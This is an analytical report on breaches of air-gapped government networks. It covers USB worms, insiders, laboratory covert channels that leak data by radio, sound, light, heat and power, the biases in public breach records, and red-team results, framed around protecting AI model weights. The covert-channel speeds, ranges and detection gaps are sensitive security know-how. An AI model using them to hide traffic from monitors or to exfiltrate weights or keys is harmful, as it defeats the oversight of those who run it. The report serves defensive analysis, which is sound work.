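These cases involve three different problems, though news reports tend to describe them all as breaches of an isolated network. An air gap fails when an outsider gets code or data across it. There is no air gap when a network path leads in from outside, whether or not the owner knows about it. An air gap is irrelevant when the person who takes the data already has permission to use the network.

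| Case | What happened to the air gap | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz, 2008 | Failed (though the networks may have had thin links to the internet) | Switching off autorun |
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Failed | Checks on contractors and their drives |
| Operation Highland, found by 2026 | Absent | Removing every login path from connected machines |
| South Korean intranet, 2016 | Absent | Inspecting the connections after maintenance |
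| Manning, 2010 | Irrelevant | Disabling disc burners, limiting access to cables |
| Snowden, 2012–13 | Irrelevant | A second person's approval for bulk copying |
| Teixeira, 2022–23 | Irrelevant | Supervisors reporting what they saw |

An air gap works by denying outsiders a connection. Manning was an insider, so her theft was not a failure of the air gap, even though her discs crossed it just as an infected USB drive does. Better control of discs would have made her theft harder, but the same would be true on a network connected to the internet, provided that its outgoing traffic was also watched.

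Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. If the reports of a Dutch agent at Natanz are right, he had permission to enter the site but worked for outsiders, and the malware still had to get from him to the controllers. Employees can also help an outsider by accident. The Hindustan Times recounts that when researchers left 297 flash drives around a campus of the University of Illinois, people plugged in 48% of them, mostly hoping to find the owner. Someone who does this on an isolated network has permission to be there but doesn't mean to steal anything, so the case is an ordinary failure of the gap rather than an insider attack.

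Operation Highland and the South Korean breach are of little use for judging full isolation. But a minister deciding how far to trust a network that his staff call air-gapped should count both, because he cannot be sure the gap exists until somebody has traced the cables and tested the logins. He should also count Manning, Snowden and Teixeira, because however good the gap is, it does not protect a network from the people who have to use it, and a larger project has more of them.

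## Can data cross an air gap without a drive, a cable or a person?

In the cases so far, data crossed on a drive, over a cable or with an insider. Computers also give off radio waves, sound, light and heat, and researchers have used each of these to carry data out of an isolated machine. A signal path like this, which nobody built for communication, is called a covert channel. In the laboratory, covert channels can leak a password or an encryption key over a few metres. They are far too slow to carry away a large AI model, and nobody has publicly documented an attack that used a covert channel.

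### A leaking cipher machine

In 1943, engineers at Bell Labs noticed that each time a machine for enciphering military teleprinter messages moved on a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope (an instrument that displays electrical signals) in a distant part of the laboratory. They found that they could read the original message from the spikes, according to an NSA history written in 1972 and declassified in 2007.

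The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, doubted that messages could be read from the machine's signals outside a laboratory. Bell Labs engineers set up in a building across the street from its cipher centre in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text. Bell Labs worked out how to shield and filter the machine, but refitting the Army's machines during the war was impractical, so the Army told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around their communications centres. Outsiders could still come within about 50 feet of the middle, closer than the engineers had been when they read the messages.

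Shielding and distance are still the main defences. The US government's TEMPEST rules cover both, limiting how strongly equipment may radiate and how close outsiders may come to it. Spies have exploited such leaks. Peter Wright, a former MI5 officer, wrote in his 1987 memoir that British intelligence used a microphone in the Egyptian embassy in London in 1956 to hear clerks setting their cipher machine.

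The Bell machine leaked by accident, and only the message it was enciphering. An attacker can use malware to make a computer leak and can choose what data it sends.

### How malware turns a computer into a transmitter

Much of the modern research comes from Mordechai Guri's group. The group assumes that malware is already running on the isolated computer, perhaps after arriving on a USB drive, and that the attacker has a receiver nearby, so its experiments test only the last stage of a theft.

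Guri (2024), in *RAMBO*, used a computer's memory as the transmitter and a software-defined radio as the receiver. When a processor writes to memory, rapid changes in voltage and current give off weak radio waves. In the simplest version, the malware writes to memory continuously for a fixed time to send a 1 and pauses for the same time to send a 0. Each group of bits begins with a known alternating pattern, so the receiver can tell where the group starts.

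Three ordinary desktop computers sent 1,000 bits a second over 3 metres, with 2% to 4% of the bits arriving wrong. At 100 bits a second the signal reached 7 metres without errors. A 4,096-bit encryption key takes about 4 seconds to send at the higher speed, but about 80 to 160 of its bits would be wrong, so the malware would have to send extra bits for the receiver to correct the errors. At the lower speed the key takes about 41 seconds and arrives intact. At 5,000 bits a second and above, Guri found error rates mostly above 5%.

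An attacker also has to get the receiver within range, and a software-defined radio with an antenna would look out of place in a secure building. In *COVID-bit*, Guri (2022) reached the same top speed with a phone or laptop and a one-dollar antenna, which a spy could disguise as headphones. The malware varies the load on the processor to change how the computer's power supply switches current on and off, which produces low-frequency radio waves. The range was about 2 metres. In Guri's scenario, a visitor or disloyal employee stands in the corridor with the phone while the computer transmits through the wall. He also suggests an attacker could hide a tiny receiver near the computer, possibly inside equipment the site has bought.

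A covert channel is more useful to someone who can get as close as the corridor outside a computer's room but cannot log in. Someone with permission to use the computer has easier ways to steal from it, as Chelsea Manning showed by copying files onto discs.

Other experiments use receivers that staff might unknowingly bring in. *AIR-FI* (2020) uses radio signals from a computer's memory that fall in the Wi-Fi band, so malware on a nearby laptop or phone could pick them up. AirHopper, an older channel, used radio waves from a video cable, which a phone could receive as FM radio. It reached 480 bits a second, according to the comparison in *xLED* (2017).

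### Sound, light, heat and power

Guri (2025) tested a smartwatch as the receiver in *SmartAttack*. The computer's speaker plays tones just above what most people can hear, and malware on an employee's watch records them and later sends the data on by Wi-Fi or a phone network. He reports speeds of up to 50 bits a second and distances of more than 6 metres, but combining the two causes many errors. With a laptop as the transmitter, 12.5% of the bits were wrong at 6 metres and 50 bits a second, while at 5 bits a second there were no errors at any distance up to 9 metres.

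The SmartAttack error rates are also less precise than they look. Almost every one is a multiple of one twenty-fourth (4.2%, 8.3%, 12.5%), which suggests that each test sent only about 24 bits. At 50 bits a second, the laptop's signal failed completely at 8 metres but arrived without errors at 9. The experiment shows that a watch can receive such a signal but provides little evidence of how reliably it can do so.

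*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) describes a channel that uses the power supplied by a USB port. Many sites block file transfers over USB but still let staff plug in a mouse or charge a phone. Malware with administrator rights sends bits by repeatedly changing the state of the port or device, so that a phone starts and stops charging or the light on a mouse goes on and off. An app on an Android phone can read the bits from the phone's battery status. With an iPhone, someone had to watch the charging symbol.

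The charging phones received 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second. A 128-bit password would take more than eight minutes to send, and the phone's screen might keep lighting up during that time. The mouse reached 1 bit a second on a Windows laptop, but none of the five devices Choi and colleagues tried worked this way on a desktop running Ubuntu Linux. They could also pick up radio signals from the USB cable, but only with the antenna touching it. They did not measure error rates, and they say a user or a monitoring program might notice the signalling.

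The lights on routers and keyboards can also carry data to a camera or light sensor, as *CTRL-ALT-LED* (2019) showed for keyboards. Malware can blink them directly, which is much faster than switching a mouse off and on. Heat is a far slower channel. In a method called BitWhisper, one computer warms up and cools down while temperature sensors in the computer beside it take readings. This works in both directions and needs no extra equipment if an isolated computer and an infected, internet-connected one stand side by side.

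Magnetic channels are a particular concern because low-frequency magnetic fields can pass through metal enclosures that stop radio waves. *ODINI* (2018) calculated a theoretical limit of 300 bits a second close to a desktop or server, falling to 30 within a metre and a half. Real speeds are usually lower. PowerHammer, a channel from Guri's group, instead sends data by varying how much electricity the computer draws, and a sensor on the building's wiring measures the changes.

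The table gives one or two examples of each type, not always the fastest. Keyboard lights can signal faster than the mouse light, and Choi and colleagues list MOSQUITO, a sound channel that uses speakers or headphones as microphones and reached 166 bits a second. Most experiments did not reach their highest speed and longest distance together. The last column assumes the highest speed and no errors.

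| Type | Experiment | Highest rate | Longest distance | Receiver | Time to send a 4,096-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Guri, RAMBO | 1,000 bits a second | 7 m, at 100 bits a second | Software-defined radio | 4 seconds |
| Radio | Guri, COVID-bit | 1,000 bits a second | About 2 m | Phone or laptop with a small antenna | 4 seconds |
| Magnetic | *ODINI* | 300 bits a second (theoretical) | 1.5 m | Magnetic sensor | 14 seconds |
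| Sound | Guri, SmartAttack | 50 bits a second | More than 6 m | Smartwatch | 82 seconds |
| Light | Choi and colleagues, mouse light | 1 bit a second | Line of sight; no distance given | Camera or observer | 68 minutes |
| Heat | BitWhisper | 8 bits an hour | 0.4 m | Neighbouring computer | 21 days |
| Power | PowerHammer | 1,000 bits a second | Along the wiring; no distance given | Current sensor on the power line | 4 seconds |
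| Power | Choi and colleagues, charging | 0.25 bits a second | Phone plugged in | Phone | 4.6 hours |

### Keys and model weights

A covert channel is fast enough to leak small secrets. At 1,000 bits a second, RAMBO could send a short text document in 40 seconds and keystrokes in real time. Ten pages of research notes, at about 3,000 characters a page, would take four minutes. That could be a serious loss for an AI project if the notes explained a new training method.

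An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 1,000 bits a second would take about 254 years. Someone at the machine with a fast USB disk, copying about 550 megabytes a second, could take it in half an hour.

Better methods would not easily make up such a difference. Even a small model of 10 gigabytes would take two and a half years to send at this speed. If a thousand computers could transmit different parts at once without interfering with one another, the terabyte would still take about three months, and the attacker would need receivers within a few metres of all of them. None of these experiments attempted such parallel transmission.

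A thief might still use a covert channel to help steal weights. Suppose an isolated laboratory sends a finished model to another agency on an encrypted disk, and a thief copies the disk on the way. The copy is useless without the key, but malware inside the laboratory could leak the key in seconds, giving the thief the whole model. Keeping keys in separate hardware that never passes them to the computer would remove much of this danger.

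### Signals going in

An attacker who wants to sabotage an isolated system may not need to get data out of it, only to tell malware inside when to act. Until recently, researchers had studied sending signals in much less than getting data out, and the known methods of sending them in needed a sensor, such as a microphone or a camera.

In *Talking to the Airgap*, Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025) turned embedded devices that have no radio into radio receivers. Embedded devices are the small computers built into other equipment. The metal tracks on a device's circuit board act as crude antennas, and the chip turns the radio waves they pick up into small voltage changes. Most such chips contain a circuit for measuring voltage, which malware can read to tell whether a transmitter outside is on (a 1) or off (a 0).

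All 14 devices tested responded to radio signals, including a drone and eight cryptocurrency wallets, some of which the makers advertise as air-gapped. In a fuller test, an ordinary development board received about 12,000 bits at 1,000 bits a second, with no errors at 3 metres and 781 errors in 12,565 bits (6.2%) at 20 metres. The signal also got through a concrete wall when the board was 5 metres away. The transmitter was fairly strong, at about 20 watts. At 50 milliwatts, the range fell to 1 metre.

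The paper's summary gives speeds of up to 100,000 bits a second, but these come from a separate test in which an alternating pattern was still recognisable. Staat and colleagues did not send data at that speed over 20 metres. Their test conditions were also easier than an attacker's would be. They put their own software on the devices, which for the wallets meant replacing the chips with identical blank ones. They tested the circuit boards without their cases and decoded the signals on another computer. They did not test office computers or AI servers, but a data centre's power and cooling systems also contain embedded controllers, and somebody trying to stop a training run might prefer to attack those.

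Earlier channels into isolated systems relied on a suitable sensor. In the comparison by Staat and colleagues, a laser aimed at an indicator light, which can also detect light, carried 18,200 bits a second over 25 metres. Infrared light reached a camera 130 metres away at 100 bits a second. Both need a clear line of sight. Another team used a temperature sensor to pick up radio signals, but received only 2.5 bits a second with a transmitter in the kilowatt range.

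Even these low speeds may be enough for sabotage. If malware arrives with 256 actions already prepared, eight bits are enough to choose one of them. Repeating a short command largely overcomes errors. At an error rate of 6.2%, a 16-bit command sent once has only about a 36% chance of arriving intact. If the attacker sends it five times and the malware uses the most common value for each bit, the chance rises to about 97%, assuming that errors occur independently. The five copies take less than a tenth of a second at 1,000 bits a second.

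A radio channel would weaken one of the main protections an air gap gives. An operator using USB drives has to wait for somebody to carry each command across, and Stuxnet's makers had to build nearly all their decisions into the worm beforehand. With a radio channel, they could have waited for a convenient moment, changed targets, or made the worm erase itself when investigators came close.

A saboteur who knows the right date in advance can set a timer, so a channel into the network is most useful when the timing depends on outside events. For example, a government might hide malware in a rival's AI project during peacetime and send the command to activate it only in a crisis. Someone would still have to get a transmitter close enough, and without a channel out, the attacker would not learn whether the command had worked.

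### Has anyone used one?

When ESET published its study in 2021, it knew of no publicly disclosed attack that had used a covert channel. It mentioned "alleged sightings" in real attacks, without naming them, but said that nobody had published a peer-reviewed analysis of one. The later toolkits from GoldenJackal, APT31 and others also relied on USB drives.

The best-known allegation dates from 2013, when Dragos Ruiu, a Canadian security consultant, said that malware he called badBIOS had spread through his laboratory and that infected laptops were communicating by high-pitched sound. Other researchers examined files he released and found nothing unusual. Research has since shown that laptops in a room can form a network using inaudible sound, so his claim was possible, though unproven.

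There is better evidence of radio transmitters hidden in hardware. In January 2014 the New York Times reported that since at least 2008 the NSA had used tiny circuit boards and USB cards that communicate by radio to reach computers with no internet connection. In most cases a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to put the hardware in place. These devices are not covert channels in the sense used here, because they were built to communicate, but the difference hardly matters to the owner of an isolated network. An agency that can get a transmitter into the building has little reason to rely on the weak signal from a memory chip.

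The lack of known cases may mean that covert channels are impractical. An attacker must first get malware inside, usually through a drive, a supplier or an insider, and the same route can often bring the data out. The attacker also needs a receiver within a few metres, whereas most of the toolkits ESET studied let a spy work from another country. A foreign service that must send someone to the site anyway could give that person a drive instead of a receiver.

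Attackers may also have used covert channels without anyone noticing, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Security companies receive no telemetry from isolated computers. A USB toolkit leaves files on drives and on the connected computer, where security software may find them. A radio signal leaves no such files, and the attacker takes the receiver away. If the malware then deleted itself, an investigator might find nothing.

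The argument that covert channels are impractical is more convincing for attackers who work remotely, who would give up their main advantage, than for an intelligence service that can rent the office next door to a valuable target. Investigators who have analysed malware built for isolated networks have not found a transmitter of this sort in its code, so the channels are probably not in common use. The public evidence does not rule out occasional use against a few targets.

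### Shielding and distance

A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure around a computer, blocks radio waves. Copper foil blocked RAMBO's signal in Guri's tests, though he notes that enclosing every computer is too expensive for most organisations. A whole room can also be shielded. The same metal keeps signals out, and Staat and colleagues could no longer detect their transmitter after wrapping a device's plastic case in aluminium foil.

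Ordinary TEMPEST tests measure only the signals that equipment gives off, not whether it can receive them, so a site could pass and still have a device that responds to a strong transmitter outside. Better circuit boards reduce reception but do not prevent it. When Staat and colleagues added a continuous layer of grounded metal to a board of their own design, the signal on some of its connections became much weaker, but 53 of its 87 possible ways of receiving still worked.

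Keeping equipment apart can stop some leaks that metal shielding does not. The magnetic signals that pass through a Faraday cage fade within a metre or two, so keeping phones and other sensors out of the room prevents most of them from being picked up. US and NATO rules also separate "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, from "black" equipment, which does not. In practice this can mean separate hardware and no radio receivers within several metres. This separation would also defeat BitWhisper, which needs the two computers to be almost touching.

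The distances in these papers are not safe limits. A laboratory with modest equipment may pick up a signal from 7 metres, but an intelligence service with better antennas and more patience could do so from further away. The Bell Labs engineers read their signals from 24 metres with 1943 technology. A site that cannot control the surrounding buildings needs shielding as well.

Cheaper measures that depend on staff include forbidding phones and smartwatches, removing speakers and microphones, and stopping people charging personal devices from sensitive computers. Guri warns that a ban on watches is hard to enforce and may annoy staff. Software that looks for suspicious activity is less promising. He found that monitoring memory and processors produced many false alarms, because computers constantly use both for legitimate work. Jamming the signals can interfere with other equipment.

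ESET advises defenders to block the methods that known malware uses before addressing covert channels. This advice suits a company that sells security software, but the evidence supports it. A site that spends its budget on copper shielding while staff bring in unchecked drives is guarding against the less likely attack. The order might change for a national AI project, because shielding a few rooms where people handle encryption keys would cost far less than shielding an entire data centre, and a covert channel is much better suited to stealing those keys than the model weights.

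## What can discovered intrusions say about undiscovered ones?

The lack of any published covert-channel attack is weak evidence that nobody has carried one out, because an intrusion into an isolated network becomes public only if somebody notices it, works out what it is, and decides to publish, usually after linking it to a known group. For the same reason, the known intrusions are a biased sample. They can prove that an attack is possible, but their number doesn't show how common such attacks are.

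### How a case becomes public

Noticing an intrusion is probably the hardest step, because isolated computers send no telemetry to security companies. A connected toolkit has a part that runs on internet-connected computers, where security software may detect it. Most of the known toolkits were probably discovered this way. ESET found GoldenJackal's file collector on a connected computer, and Ruby Jumper became public without any known isolated victim. Investigators can find an offline toolkit only on the isolated computer itself or on a drive that somebody hands in.

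Attackers also remove evidence. *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries' Hackers* (The Intercept, 2018) quotes a former intelligence official as saying that "there were cleanup efforts" after Stuxnet began to spread out of control in 2010.

Three of the 17 toolkits in ESET's (2021) study are publicly known only because someone leaked CIA documents. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016 from a software development network separate from the agency's main one. The network had no user activity monitoring and no effective controls on removable media. The CIA learned of the loss only a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. If the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true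 of the vast majority of data on the agency's other specialised systems.

Investigators who detect part of an intrusion still have to work out what it does. ESET detected GoldenJackal's tools in August 2019 but did not publish its findings on them until October 2024. Such toolkits can have several components that researchers have to study together, and anyone who found only the ones on internet-connected computers might reasonably take them for ordinary spyware. ESET could not identify how the operators of Ramsay got their stolen files out.

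Attribution affects which attackers appear in the record more than how many cases it contains, because researchers can publish a case without naming a culprit, as Kaspersky did with TetrisPhantom. But it can still keep some cases out, since a government that recognises an ally's malware has a good reason to keep quiet about it. The Intercept's article describes a leaked set of NSA tools for recognising other countries' hackers on machines the agency had broken into. For some files, operators were told that they were looking at a "friendly tool" and should ask for help.

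Governments also classify breaches of their own networks. The same NSA tools show that by 2013 the agency was tracking at least 45 state hacking operations, some of which may still be unknown to outside researchers. It seems to have been tracking some of the DarkHotel group's tools in 2011, about three years before anyone described them publicly. The agency's list covers all kinds of state hacking, so we can't tell from it how many of the 45 operations could cross an air gap. The first entry is Agent.btz. The Intercept dates the list to 2007, a year before NSA analysts found the worm on classified networks, so either the date is imprecise or the agency knew of the worm earlier than officials have said.

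Security companies publish more than governments do, but they see only the computers that run their products or the victims who hire them. All 17 toolkits attacked Windows, which may partly reflect where these companies look. Velvet Ant altered the login software on Linux machines and went unnoticed for years.

### What counts, and out of how many

ESET counts malware only if it has a hidden offline channel back to the attacker, which excludes malware that enters on a drive and damages a machine without sending anything back. ESET's finding that every toolkit was built for espionage therefore follows partly from this definition and is poor evidence that sabotage is rare.

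Loose use of the word "air-gapped" distorts the count in the other direction by adding cases such as Operation Highland. Calculating a breach rate also requires the number of isolated networks in the world, which nobody has published. In October 2018 the US military alone had 104 sites handling technical information about missile defence, all of it on classified networks, according to *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018) by the DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor. Counting toolkits does not give the number of breaches either, because attackers might use one toolkit against a single embassy and another against fifty ministries.

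Some of the missing cases would make isolation look better. An attack that fails at the gap leaves malware only on a connected computer, so investigators may never learn that its target was an isolated network. A network that nobody has breached produces no report. The record is missing both successful and failed intrusions, and no one knows which it is missing more of.

### How long intruders stay hidden

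Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions, publishes the best-known figures for dwell time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days for espionage cases, meaning that half lasted longer and half ended sooner. The median for all its investigations in 2025 was 14 days. Several of the known air-gap toolkits ran for years before anyone exposed them, but the figures measure different things:

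| Case | Time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, all cases in 2025 | 14 days (median) | Intrusion to discovery |
| Mandiant, espionage in 2025 | 122 days (median) | Intrusion to discovery |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM malware | 393 days (average) | Intrusion to discovery |
| Stuxnet, speed version | About 1 year | First wave to discovery |
| Stuxnet, valve version | More than 5 years | First appearance to identification |
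| GoldenJackal, first toolkit | More than 5 years | First detected use to publication |

GoldenJackal's five years are about 15 times Mandiant's espionage median, but the two figures measure different periods, so the ratio does not show how much longer isolation lets intruders hide. Mandiant counts until an organisation learns of the intrusion. The figure for GoldenJackal's toolkit runs until ESET published, and the embassy may have known earlier. Stuxnet's figures start when it first appeared anywhere in the world, rather than when it reached Natanz.

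Both sets of figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, many of which will be long. These have no end date, so they cannot be included in a median. Even for known intrusions, the start date is sometimes a guess. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations commonly keep activity logs for only 90 days, so the logs would not show the arrival of an intruder who entered 122 days ago.

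The BRICKSTORM malware gives a better hint of how missing telemetry affects dwell time. Attackers install it on network appliances that cannot run ordinary security software, and it stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. A few very long cases can raise an average much more than a median, so this figure does not show that missing telemetry tripled the dwell time. Still, the longest stays were on machines that security companies could not monitor. Isolated computers differ from these appliances because they can run local security software.

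Isolated networks also differ in how their owners learn of intrusions. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims first detected the intrusion themselves 52% of the time, an outside party told them 34% of the time, and the attackers told them 14% of the time, usually to demand money. Spies don't demand ransoms, and outsiders see little of what happens on an isolated network, so its owners have to make most discoveries themselves.

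### Estimating the hidden toolkits

Suppose that 20 toolkits are public, slightly below the actual count of at least 22. If every toolkit in existence had an 80% chance of being found and published, those 20 would be about 80% of the total. The total would then be about 25 (20 divided by 0.8), with five hidden. At a 20% chance, the total would be about 100, with 80 hidden. At 5%, it would be about 400, with 380 hidden.

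No one knows what percentage of intrusions reach the public record, but 20% is not an especially pessimistic estimate. If two thirds of cases get through each of the four steps (noticing, analysis, attribution and publication), only about 20% get through all of them, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.198. The record can therefore miss most cases even if each step works fairly well.

Some types of toolkit are also more likely to be discovered than others, which can distort their proportions in the public record. Suppose that 16 of the 20 public toolkits are connected and four are offline. If investigators find 80% of connected toolkits but only 10% of offline ones, then 20 connected and 40 offline toolkits exist. Offline toolkits would be a fifth of the public record but two thirds of the real total. These numbers are invented, but ESET may similarly have found offline toolkits to be rarer because they are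 harder to discover, not because attackers use them less.

Recent toolkits are probably scarce in the record because toolkits take years to be discovered. If this often takes five years, most of the toolkits that attackers first used in 2024 would still be undiscovered in 2026, so a fall in new discoveries would not show that attackers had lost interest.

### What silence proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence in a claim. It uses three probabilities: how likely the claim seemed beforehand, how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

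No confirmed report exists of an intelligence service using a covert channel against an isolated government network. Before taking this into account, a cautious official might think it as likely as not that such an attack has happened. She can picture 100 possible histories of the world, 50 with such an attack and 50 without.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack has happened, and a 5% chance that the public would learn about it if it had. Out of 100 such cases, 50 would have no attack and so no confirmed report. The other 50 would have an attack, and on average 2.5 of those would be reported. That leaves 97.5 cases without a report, 47.5 of which include an attack. The lack of reports therefore lowers the estimated chance of an attack from 50% to about 49%.

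If the public had an 80% chance of learning of the attack, only 10 of the 50 histories with an attack would be silent. Of the 60 silent histories, 10 would then contain an attack, so her belief should fall to 17%. In general, if her starting belief is *p* and the chance of discovery is *d*, her new belief is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Starting belief | 5% chance of discovery | 20% chance of discovery | 80% chance of discovery |
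|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 44% | 17% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 8% | 2% |

When discovery is unlikely, the official's conclusion depends almost entirely on what she believed beforehand. The absence of discovered attacks is not proof that the claim is true either. Someone who thought covert-channel attacks implausible for other reasons, such as the need to put a receiver within a few metres, can still think so.

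The absence of public cases is stronger evidence against frequent use than against rare use. If the services had made 20 such attacks, each with a separate 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that all 20 stayed secret would be 36%. A starting belief of 50% that they had made 20 attacks would therefore fall to 26%. For 100 attacks, it would fall below 1%. These figures assume that the chances are independent, which may be wrong because the same lack of telemetry could hide every attack.

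### What the bias leaves standing

One confirmed case shows that a type of breach is possible, however many cases remain undiscovered. Agent.btz and Stuxnet show that malware can enter an isolated network on a USB drive, and Manning's case shows that an authorised user can carry hundreds of thousands of documents out on discs.

Claims about frequency are much weaker. The record can neither support nor refute a statement such as "one isolated network in ten suffers a breach" or "most attacks on isolated networks succeed". It also cannot show that USB drives are the usual way in, because it includes only what investigators were able to find. Blocking USB attacks first, as ESET advises, may therefore not stop most attackers.

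### Tests with a known answer

Red teams, groups of hackers who attack a network with its owner's permission, avoid part of this problem. They know what they did, so comparing their notes with the defenders' shows how many of their intrusions the defenders missed.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent testing office, publishes summaries of such exercises. Its *Information Assurance and Interoperability*, which covers 20 assessments in the 2012 fiscal year, reported that red teams with enough time nearly always got in and that "detection rates of network intrusions remained low". Defenders had minimal ability to detect what the intruders then did with information. Staff sometimes failed to report the effects of an attack because they mistook them for maintenance problems or quirks of the exercise. The Pentagon had hurried out software called the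 Host-Based Security System after Agent.btz, but most of the installations the testers saw were set up wrongly or ineffectively. Some staff still moved data between incompatible systems on portable media.

These results combine classified and unclassified networks, with no separate detection rate for the classified ones, and they do not measure how often a red team crossed an air gap. Most exercises also simulated attackers of low or medium skill, and a foreign intelligence service would probably have been harder to detect.

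Later summaries are mixed. In 2015 DOT&E found that red teams mostly used software already on the network, which is harder to spot than malware, although one local team of hunters did find the red team by reading the logs. By 2018, DOT&E reported, red teams were more often having trouble getting in or staying in. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, covering nearly 40 assessments in 2019, warned of a widening gap between red teams and hostile states, so a network that passes such a test may still be open to a state. DOT&E's 2022 report said the assumption that adversaries had already breached the military's networks was "borne out by years" of its assessments. A year later DOT&E reported that commands almost always did better when it tested them again.

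Audits instead measure whether defenders had the means to notice an intruder. For the missile-defence audit, the Inspector General's staff visited five of the 104 sites and looked only at classified networks. Three of the five had left known flaws unfixed, some of them dating back to 1990 (Euronews, 2018). One classified network had no intrusion detection. Nextgov's *Poor Security Could Leave U.S. Defenseless Against Missile Attacks* (2018) reported that, eight years after Manning's arrest, some users could still save unencrypted data to removable drives without being monitored.

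The auditors did not choose the five sites at random, so their results cannot be generalized to the other 99. They looked for weak controls, not intruders, and the public report does not establish that anyone broke in. But an intrusion into a network with no intrusion detection would be very unlikely to enter the public record. The DoD Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) checked whether the armed forces had corrected earlier problems at six bases where staff connect to SIPRNet.

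Some of the missing data are secret. In 2017 DOT&E put its findings on incident reporting, and on the devices that pass data between networks of different classification, into a classified report. Other data do not exist. In 2021 DOT&E complained that the Pentagon's contracts with commercial cloud companies did not let it independently test the infrastructure holding some of its classified data.

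Governments could release a few figures without exposing any particular network. The most useful would be the share of red-team intrusions that defenders of isolated networks detected, and how long detection took. A thorough forensic search of isolated computers chosen at random would reveal more, because it would find intruders nobody had suspected. The number of computers searched would also supply the missing denominator for calculating an intrusion rate. A close search can find several intruders on one computer. In an extreme case in March 2014, Kaspersky found the tools of six hacking groups on a single machine at a Middle Eastern research institute, according to The Intercept.

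Allied governments could also estimate the number of hidden toolkits by comparing their secret lists of known toolkits. Suppose one agency knows of 20 toolkits, another knows of 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first agency has found two thirds of the toolkits that the second knows about. If it has found the same share of all toolkits, the total is about 30. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. But allies share intelligence, so their lists would overlap more than independent ones and the estimate would be too low. The method would also miss toolkits that neither agency had a chance of finding, which may include offline toolkits on unmonitored networks.

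## Do connected government networks fare better or worse?

Even a complete list of breaches of isolated networks would not show whether isolation works. That requires a comparison with the connected networks the same governments run, which are also breached. On the public record, connected networks have lost far more. But governments choose which networks to isolate, so the two kinds also differ in what they hold, who uses them and how closely they are monitored.

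### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that agencies and businesses use to manage their networks. Intruders were inside the company's network as early as January 2019, according to its chief executive, cited in GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). In spring 2020 the intruders, who worked for Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, hid a backdoor, a secret way in, in Orion's regular updates. An estimated 18,000 customers received the compromised software, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021).

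The backdoor contacted its operators over the internet, and they chose which SolarWinds customers to pursue. They got into nine federal agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies struggled to share information in SolarWinds aftermath, GAO finds*, and about 100 companies, by the White House's count. The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools, about nine months after the infected updates began circulating.

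The government has never published a total of what the agencies lost. The Justice Department said the intruders might have read about 3% of its Microsoft email accounts. It later said they had access to some prosecutors' accounts until 27 December, two weeks after the campaign became public.

An administrator at an isolated site could have carried the same update in on a disc, but the backdoor could not have reached its operators from there, just as Agent.btz could not from SIPRNet. Isolation would have defeated this operation even if nobody at the site had noticed anything wrong.

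### The theft of email from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, a China-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior US officials. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in, and could use it to make passes for other people's mailboxes. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms* lists Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon among the victims.

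The group reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It had access to some accounts for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. The emails were unclassified, but Beijing would have found them useful because many of the officials whose accounts were breached managed relations with China.

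The State Department discovered the intrusion itself and told Microsoft on 16 June, according to IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024). The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major intrusions, blamed Microsoft's security culture. The company still could not explain how the group had obtained the key. Even so, the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) calls cloud computing "an indispensable resource". Diplomats have to exchange email with people outside the government, so the State Department could not have air-gapped these mailboxes.

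### The breaches reported in late 2026

The Defense Manpower Data Center keeps more than 60 million records on troops, veterans, civilian staff, contractors and their families. On 16 July 2026 it found a flaw in a file-sharing system that had let unauthorised users open files since October 2025. ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026) cites a defence official who said the files covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 dead people. The unencrypted files included Social Security numbers and job details. Help Net Security's *Pentagon breach exposes personal data of more than 3 million people* (2026) reports that the center has not disclosed who opened the files or whether they made copies.

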